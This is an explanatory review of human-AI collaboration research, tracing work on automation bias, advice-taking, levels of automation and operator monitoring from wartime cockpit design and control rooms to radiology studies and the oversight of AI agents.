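# Human-AI collaboration research: reliance, explanation and oversight, from automation studies to AI

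## Where the research comes from and how a typical study works

Research on human-AI collaboration studies how people work with machines that advise them or do part of their job, and how to build those machines so that people can rely on them sensibly. These machines, called "aids" here, include autopilots, power plant alarms, software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays, and language models, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code on request. Most aids are right most of the time, and users have to decide when to go along with them, usually without knowing the right answer.

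This research comes from the design of aircraft and industrial plants, the psychology of taking advice, and, since about 2018, computer science.

### Cockpits and control rooms

The oldest of these lines is human factors, also called ergonomics, the study of how equipment and its operators fit together. Some of its first experiments date from 1939, when Frederic Bartlett's group at Cambridge began working on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured forces (Roscoe, 1997, *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*). Norman Mackworth, a member of the group, studied how well people keep watch.

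In the best-known early case, the US Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis in 1943 why pilots of certain bombers and fighters kept pulling up the wheels after landing when they meant to pull up the flaps. Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, saw that the two controls sat side by side and looked almost the same. On the C-47 transport plane they were apart and worked differently, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. Putting a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the landing gear control and a wedge on the end of the flap control stopped the accidents on the modified planes. Accident reports had often blamed "pilot error", but the design of the controls had caused these mistakes. Human factors researchers still look for the cause of a human mistake in the machine, change the machine, and see whether the mistake goes away.

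After the war, the subject became established in laboratories and universities. Paul Fitts led a new psychology branch at Wright Field from August 1945. In 1949, Chapanis and two colleagues published the first textbook on human factors, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis*.

Wartime controls followed the operator's hand movements. Computers changed the operator's job, and space flight made that change necessary. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, so nobody on Earth can steer a mechanical arm there by watching it move. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed giving the distant machine its own computer, which would work through the details while a person on Earth supervised.

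By 1984, supervisory control had spread beyond space to nuclear power plants, modern aircraft and military command centres. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report for the US National Research Council, describes it as an arrangement in which a computer runs a process while people set the starting conditions, monitor the computer and occasionally adjust it. The report acknowledges that little was known about such systems. It describes designers as "neophytes" at building them, though industry and government were already adopting them. It also says that experiments must use experienced operators, which makes the research slow and expensive because nuclear plant operators' time is hard to get and realistic simulators cost a lot.

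### The judge and the advisor

Psychologists who study advice instead wanted to know how a person combines someone else's opinion with their own, and at first the advice came only from people. Their standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The "judge", who alone is responsible for the decision, gives a first answer, receives the "advisor's" answer, and then gives a final one.

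When the answers are numbers, the change between the first and the last gives a simple measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart, is then advised that the answer is 600, and settles on 480 has given the advice a weight of 80/200, or 0.4. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that the person adopted it completely. The average in such experiments is close to 0.4, so people tend to give their own opinion too much weight. When two people are equally good at guessing and guess independently, the best policy is to meet halfway, at a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel.

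In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues found 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 in psychology and management alone. The studies were split between laboratory experiments and observation inside organisations.

AI researchers soon replaced the human advisor with an algorithm, which takes almost no work. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) calls the judge-advisor structure "very similar" to that of AI-assisted decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and answered again. Other researchers have used the design to compare human and AI advisors directly. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), the source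 of the advice affected whether people used it, but those who did gave human and AI advice about the same weight.

### Computer science takes up the question

The third line of research grew out of machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to predict from examples. By around 2018, such programs were predicting who would repay a loan or commit another crime, often more accurately than people could. Few people wanted to hand those decisions over entirely, for legal, ethical and safety reasons, so the program made a recommendation and a person decided. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether people made better decisions with the recommendation.

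Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 80 papers of this kind, most of them from computer science conferences between 2018 and 2021. In one popular task, participants read a defendant's profile and predict whether the police will arrest that person again within two years. Interest in this task came from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into bias in software that American courts used for such predictions. Other participants judged chest X-rays, guessed house prices, tried to spot fake hotel reviews, or decided whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold still used only because it appears in a popular old dataset. Some researchers invented tasks, such as choosing medicines for aliens. Participants have no prior knowledge of such a task, which gives the experimenter a great deal of control, but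 Lai and colleagues note that the results may not carry over to real work.

These researchers mostly wanted to know which features of an AI system help its user, such as a display of the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Human factors researchers had been asking related questions about alarms and autopilots for decades. But *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes human factors engineering and the study of human-computer interaction as having largely taken separate paths.

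### One scan and four outcomes

Despite their differences, the three groups run much the same study. A person does a task with an aid whose output is sometimes wrong, and the experimenter, who knows the correct answer, records what the person does.

In one example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious such an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen it. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

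Any one image can end in four ways:

| | The radiologist follows the AI | The radiologist does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct rating, with the AI's support | Under-reliance: the radiologist rejects good advice |
| **The AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the radiologist takes over the error | Correct rejection of bad advice |

Radiologists at every experience level did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when it was right and 19.8%, or two to three images out of 12, when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists dropped from 81.3% to 24.8%. Very experienced radiologists dropped less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but still misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

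These large effects need careful interpretation. An aid that errs on 12 of 40 images is a poor one, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not transfer directly to practice because the suggestions did not come from a working product. The radiologists also saw a suggestion in both conditions, so the difference combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. And a radiologist who gives the same rating as the AI may have reached it alone. To tell whether someone followed the aid or already agreed with it, an experimenter needs to know what that person would have answered without it, which is why the judge gives a first answer.

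A later study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham included that baseline. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. In another 14, where the tool had flagged something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool, up from 21% alone. So they over-relied on the tool when it missed a cancer, but not when it raised a false alarm. These results are only suggestive, because the study had just 10 readers and the aided round always came second.

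The effect of false alarms can depend on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. How much people over-rely on AI depends on who they are and on whether the AI raises false alarms or misses things, so a single figure for "reliance on AI" doesn't show either difference.

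### Trust, reliance and four words from 1997

Trust and reliance, two terms used throughout this research, are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude in which a person expects the aid to help them reach their goals although the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it. They often go together, but a radiologist with a long queue of scans may follow a tool she does not much trust, and another may trust it and still check everything because the stakes are high. The two failures in the table are over-reliance, which is following an aid that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting one that is right.

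Most of the older literature's terms for these failures come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

"Use" refers to operators switching the automation on or off as they choose. Trust, workload and risk all influence that choice, which is hard to predict because individuals differ so much.

Misuse is over-reliance. It includes the bad decision in the mammogram example and also failing to monitor a machine. For example, in 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and it drifted off course for about a day without the crew correcting it.

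Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators in the 1980s rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Even a good alarm can give more false alarms than true ones when the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous condition is present on one occasion in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of real cases and goes off wrongly on 1% of normal occasions. In 1,000 occasions, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. If operators learn to ignore it, the fault lies with a designer who set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

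Abuse, the fourth term, is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. The four-outcome table has no cell for abuse, because the radiologist can only choose whether to follow the AI. Someone else decided that it would be on her screen, how often it would raise a false alarm, and how many scans an hour she would have to read. Parasuraman and Riley argue that such decisions can themselves cause misuse and disuse. An experiment that records only the user's choices will miss this effect.

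### From the autopilot to the language model

This research may not fully apply to the AI of 2026, which differs from the machines studied in ways that matter to the person using it.

An autopilot of the 1980s held a heading, altitude or speed that the pilot had selected, and an instrument showed whether it was doing so. A language model can return a legal brief or a thousand lines of code. The user may keep half of it, rewrite a quarter and never read the rest, and there may be no single correct version to compare it with. Whether the user followed the AI and whether the AI was right are then no longer yes-or-no questions. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing and running code, fit this yes-or-no scheme even less well, since an early mistake may surface only much later.

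AI errors are also harder to foresee. Xu, Ge and Gao (2021), in *Human-AI interaction*, contrast older systems, which follow rules that designers fixed in advance and give determinate output, with AI systems, whose output is uncertain and which may start actions on their own. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because systems with fixed rules could also be unpredictable to their users. Xu and colleagues recall the "automation surprise" of older cockpits, where crews could not work out what the automation was doing or why.

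A language model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones, without the warning signs a failing instrument may give, such as flickering or contradicting the instrument next to it. Communications of the ACM lists plausible but false output among its reasons for a new effort on designing for trust. Fluent, assured language seems likely to increase over-reliance, but *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

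A less discussed difference is how often the system changes. A pilot could fly with the same autopilot for years and learn how it behaves. The company behind a chatbot may replace the model several times a year, so what a user has learned about the old model's weaknesses may not apply to the new one.

Human factors researchers have spent decades studying machines that usually work, so they seem well placed to study human-AI collaboration. But some within ergonomics have complained that the field has been "strangely quiet" about AI, with few papers on the subject in one of its leading journals. Part of the explanation offered is that ergonomists are cautious by temperament, holding themselves to high standards of evidence and taking time to comment on anything new. Meanwhile, explainable AI researchers have been rediscovering ideas that ergonomists developed decades earlier about how operators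 understand a machine and keep track of what it is doing, often without citing the original work.

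## Dividing work between person and machine

The designer of an aid decides which parts of a job it will do and which the person will do. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. They first tried to decide the split by listing what people and machines do well, and later by grading how much of a task the machine performs. Designers now apply such grades to AI agents, although researchers still disagree about how well the grades predict what happens in real work.

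### Fitts's list

In 1951 Paul Fitts, the psychologist who had led the Wright Field branch, edited a report on air traffic control that compared the strengths of people and machines. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from particular cases and using judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer could use it to assign each task in a job to whichever was better at it.

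Much of the human column is out of date, since AI now recognises patterns and recalls facts very well. Updating the columns would not fix the method, because it treats a job as a set of separable tasks. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), an article in *Ergonomics*, explains that people end up with whatever the machine can't do, plus the new task of watching the machine, which they do badly for reasons covered in a later section. The list also treats abilities as fixed, but in a fire or a military operation the better performer can change from one hour to the next.

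Some work is hard to assign to either the person or the machine. In a study of military transport scheduling by Emilie Roth and colleagues, the schedules that the software generated were usually obsolete because circumstances and the commander's priorities kept changing. The planners did better when they could adjust the settings behind the software's options and add their own. They then considered a wider range of schedules than they might have thought of alone.

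Giving each task to the better performer was also difficult in practice, because a designer needs data on how well people will do the task in a system that doesn't exist yet. The researcher Harold Price wrote in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think this prediction has held up.

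### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank took a different approach in 1978, in a report on undersea robots that people controlled from a distance. They allowed for many arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic. Here is their scale in its usual ten-level form, applied to an AI assistant that handles email:

| Level | What the computer does | The email assistant |
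|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user reads and answers everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every possible response: reply, forward, decline, ignore |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows three draft replies |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Shows one draft |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Sends the draft when the user clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto | Sends the draft after ten minutes unless the user cancels |
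| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends replies and reports each one |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Sends replies and keeps a log that the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Sends replies and reports those it classes as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Sends replies with no report and no way to intervene |

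Some steps up the scale change more than others. The system may write identical drafts at levels 5 and 6, but if the user ignores them, it sends none at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

The scale is mainly about decisions, so an assistant that only flags messages has no obvious place on it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by dividing a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The first stage is gathering information, such as flagging messages that seem to need an answer. The second is analysing information, such as ranking those messages by urgency. The third is deciding, such as recommending a reply, and the fourth is acting, such as sending it.

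A system then has a separate level of automation for each stage instead of a single overall level. Medical software might produce a diagnosis with no human input and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the physician. Researchers say a system has a higher "degree of automation" when it works at a higher level within a stage or also takes on later stages.

This rule can't always determine which of two systems is more automated. Suppose one assistant hides nine messages out of ten and never drafts anything, while another shows every message and suggests three replies to each. The first has a high level of automation at an early stage and the second has a low level at a later stage, so neither counts as more automated. The first may still do more damage, because its user can't answer the messages it hides.

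### What people lose when the automation stops

A high degree of automation may help a person while the machine works but leave them worse off when it fails. Wickens (2021) calls this the lumberjack analogy in a talk at NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for this trade-off in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

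| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on in a task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. All four results went in the expected direction, though the workload result was weak and findings varied a good deal between experiments. Tau also measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so a value of −0.34 could mean that people took a second longer to recover or that they failed altogether.

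The loss was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the email assistant, that is the step from ranking messages to recommending replies. In six experiments that included this step, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, judging by the team's table of results.

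To explain this, the team suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and that they need this awareness when the automation stops. The team advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over would matter. It also doubted the older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

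*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some support for keeping the person involved in the decision. In the experiment's simulated combat task, partial automation left the pilot in control of the weapon's release while the computer located and identified the target. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

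These results apply only indirectly to language models. In the takeover measure, "failure" meant a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand. A language model more often keeps working but produces a bad draft. The 2014 analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, so its takeover figures leave out the errors that matter most to someone using an AI assistant.

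### The dispute over control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear plant operation, doubted that the trade-off applied to experts at all. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Two of these used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched what they knew. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. According to their table, of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured takeover, and it found no effect. They accept that the 2014 results may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

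*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports a test of licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped the crews follow operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. During the scenarios, a pressure relief valve stuck open. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault and did not change their workload as predicted. It improved their situation awareness, contrary to what the lumberjack analogy suggests.

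Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). The most serious is that the valve failed but the procedure system did not. A working aid for managing faults could well help people handle one.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real effect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack analogy, as they reported more trouble staying "in the loop" as automation increased.

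Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to address the complaint about sample size, and again found no effect on response time or task performance. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers had not agreed on what counts as automation failure, and used three aviation events to show that a narrow definition leaves out too much. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, the automatic throttle worked as designed, but a faulty altimeter reading led it to cut engine power during the approach.

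The objection about the valve is good because we can't learn much about what happens when an aid fails from an experiment in which it never does. The objection also shows how narrow the original claim was. Studies of students doing laboratory tasks give the trade-off reasonable support, but it is largely untested among experts, and eight crews are too few to rule it out. A designer has some reason to keep an expert involved in decisions, but no basis for predicting how much worse that expert would do in an emergency if left out of them.

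Some practitioners have given up on levels of automation for a different reason. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had written policies around a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the possible combinations don't fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

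Wickens (2017) continues to defend the idea in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

### Teammate or tool

A level of automation describes who does what at a given moment, but people who work together keep changing this division. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reviews field studies which found that members of hospital, emergency and military teams move in and out of one another's roles as needed, sometimes without training for them. They can do this because they pay some attention to each other's work.

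In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues asked what a machine would need in order to take part in that kind of work, and set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The machine would have to:

1. keep to a basic agreement to work together
2. model what the others intend
3. be predictable
4. accept direction
5. make its own state and intentions obvious
6. interpret signals about the state and intentions of the others
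7. negotiate goals
8. plan jointly with the others
9. help direct everyone's attention
10. keep the cost of all this coordination down.

Xu (2021) judged in *User Centered Design (VI)* that research was only starting to move from ordinary human-computer interaction towards an early form of cooperation between people and machines.

The US National Academies took up the idea in a 2022 report on human-AI teaming, which uses the word "team" without implying that the machine has human qualities or is a person's equal. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* takes a similar position and argues that machines should share in solving problems, because a person whose only job is to watch and step in will often step in too late.

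Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on user interfaces, thinks AI should be a powerful tool, or "supertool", and objects to calling it a teammate. According to Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, the concern is that the teammate metaphor will mislead developers into building systems that people can't control. Shneiderman also rejects the assumption behind a single scale of automation, that more automation means less human control. A digital camera, for example, offers a lot of both. It sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can override any setting.

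Xu accepts the concern but keeps the idea of collaboration, provided that people lead and make the final decisions. Shneiderman wants that too, so they disagree mostly about how the teammate metaphor affects designers. Most of Klein's challenges apply equally to a good tool, which should be predictable, easy to direct and clear about what it is doing. Negotiating goals is harder to expect of a tool. If a user tells the email assistant to send an angry reply at midnight, a tool sends it, while a teammate might suggest waiting until morning. Some users would welcome that suggestion, and others would think the software was overstepping.

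### Levels for AI agents

The arrival of AI agents has revived interest in levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five of them by the role that the user plays:

- An *operator* directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over a task.
- A *consultant* gives information and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
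- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky.
- An *observer* can watch the agent and shut it down.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face proposed a different scale the same year, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. Their scale grades systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code by itself. Mitchell and colleagues argue against building systems at this top level.

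Like Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, both scales run along a single line from human control to machine control. Approval and the power to stop the machine still mark important points on Feng's scale. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from ability, since a developer can take a very capable model and still leave every decision to the user.

Neither scale gives each of the four stages its own level, which makes some common arrangements hard to place. A coding agent may be allowed to read any file, required to ask before installing software, and forbidden to delete a database. It has a different level for each kind of action, like the aircraft whose features didn't fit the airlines' ladder. Long tasks cause a further problem because the 1978 scale grades one decision at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. A user who approves the plan at the start has much less control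 than one who approves each step.

Approval also assumes that the user can judge what the agent proposes. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* notes that Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. Someone who approves a thousand lines of code without being able to check them is formally at level 5 of the old scale, but has little more control than at level 7, where the machine acts first and reports afterwards. The level describes the permissions a designer has set, not how people use them, which is a question for research on oversight.

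## Monitoring a machine that seldom fails

When a machine takes over most of a job, the person who used to do it often stays on to watch the machine and step in if it goes wrong. In the early 1980s the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this task is impossible, and researchers have been testing parts of her argument ever since.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over in abnormal conditions. Her argument goes like this:

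1. The company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator.
2. The operator must still check that the system is working, and take over when it isn't.
3. Checking means watching for events that hardly ever happen, and people can't do that for more than about half an hour.
4. Taking over requires knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment, which a person who hasn't been controlling it lacks.
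5. Taking over also requires practised skill, which fades while the machine does the work.
6. So the operator has a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

She adds a difficulty unrelated to boredom. A computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement either.

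The obvious remedies have their own problems. An alarm can detect rare faults, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where a fault leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

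A later section covers how skill fades. The evidence on the other steps is mixed, and some of it supports Bainbridge's conclusion for reasons she did not give.

### Half an hour at the dial

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, whose wartime research at Cambridge began with the problem of radar operators searching for submarines. Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, for two hours. When it occasionally jumped a double step, they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, and between 26% and 28% in each half-hour after that. Researchers call this early decline the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in people who watch for intruders on computer networks, operate partly automated trains or control industrial processes.

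Detection did decline, but people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals after two hours, so this evidence doesn't support Bainbridge's wording that the task is impossible. But Mackworth's signals came about 24 times an hour, while a plant operator may wait months for a serious fault. The dial experiment doesn't show how well people watch for events that rare.

Mackworth's participants also had nothing else to do, which is unusual in real jobs. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave forty participants other work during four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constantly high or constantly low share of malfunctions.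 For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse at spotting failures. They detected about a third of them, while people with the changeable routine detected about four-fifths. Some of the steady routines were unreliable throughout, so high reliability alone can't explain the difference. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well with either routine.

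These participants could stay alert for half an hour. They missed failures because they had other work to do and the machine's steady performance gave them little reason to check it. This counts against Bainbridge's premise, which concerns the limits of attention to a single dull display, but operators nearly always have other work, so the practical problem remains. The routine also failed several times in each session, far more often than most real equipment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when failures are rare.

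Designers would not make a machine unreliable just to keep its operator alert, and Bainbridge had already warned that extra failures would reduce the operator's trust in it. Parasuraman's group later had people do the monitored task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they caught more failures afterwards.

### Taking over

Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were forming predictions and decisions they could use later, not just learning the current readings. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this.

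Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). A person is "out of the loop" when automation has taken over the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. In their experiment, an expert system, an older kind of AI, handled a navigation task and then failed. After the failure, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving the results. If so, a better display won't be enough, because people can see all the information and still not think it through.

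Finding that operators decide more slowly is a much weaker result than finding that they cannot decide at all, and how much a delay matters depends on the process. Bainbridge herself noted that an operator can take over a process that will run by itself for several minutes, but not one that needs a response within seconds. The experiment with licensed nuclear crews described earlier found better situation awareness with more automation, but the automation never failed during the experiment.

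Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. These accidents show that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, but the count doesn't show how common it is or how many accidents the same automation prevented.

### One grounding and three terms

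Researchers use the terms complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness for what goes wrong when people monitor machines. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, mentioned earlier, involved all three. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, its satellite receiver lost the signal from its antenna and began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours, until the ship was 17 miles off course.

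*Complacency* means checking an automatic system less than its chance of failure warrants. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but always from the same satellite receiver. They did not compare that position with the one from the separate radio navigation set on the bridge, which would have revealed the error.

*Automation bias* means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a ship's officer saw a radar target about where the display led him to expect a certain buoy, and assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye. It was a different buoy, marking a wreck.

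The officers suffered a *loss of situation awareness*. They believed they were in the shipping lane to Boston when they were heading for the shoals off Nantucket.

These problems don't always occur together. If the receiver had kept working, an equally complacent crew would have known the ship's position all the way to Boston. A diligent crew could also lose track of the ship's position if the display were confusing enough.

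### Missed events and wrong instructions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, looked for both in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automatic monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map were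 always right.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on the project, gives the average results:

| | With the monitor | Without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the six on which the monitor was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | (no instructions) |
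| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the monitor did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that it handled well and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) nevertheless treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. Whether the tradeoff is good depends on the events, since a pilot might gladly accept it for routine radio calls but refuse it for engine fires.

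The results also bear on Bainbridge's claim that the human monitor's task is impossible. Students working without the automated aid caught nearly all of the six events it failed to flag, so the events were easy enough to see. Students with the aid could have caught them too, since they had perfectly accurate gauges to check. Bainbridge's claim is more convincing where a person has worse judgement than the machine and no independent evidence to check.

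The students don't seem to have made these errors because they overestimated the monitor's reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the monitor had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

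In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction and telling people that they must verify all made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 under ordinary training, but didn't change omission errors. A likely reason is that an instruction gives people a moment at which to check, and they have no such cue when the machine gives no instruction.

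Professionals make these errors as well. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may reflect the kind of pilot they were more than the effect of accountability. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing readings that would have supported their decision but had never appeared. An investigator who relied on interviews with such pilots would think the decision was better founded than it was.

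The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described at the start, is a modern test of commission errors. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong rating when it overstated how suspicious an image was. The radiologists had a harder task than Skitka's students, whose gauges were never wrong. A mammogram needs interpretation, and an unsure radiologist has some reason to defer to a system that began with a perfect record. The errors therefore probably reflect both automation bias and a sensible policy of deferring to the system, which failed because the experimenters deliberately made some later ratings wrong.

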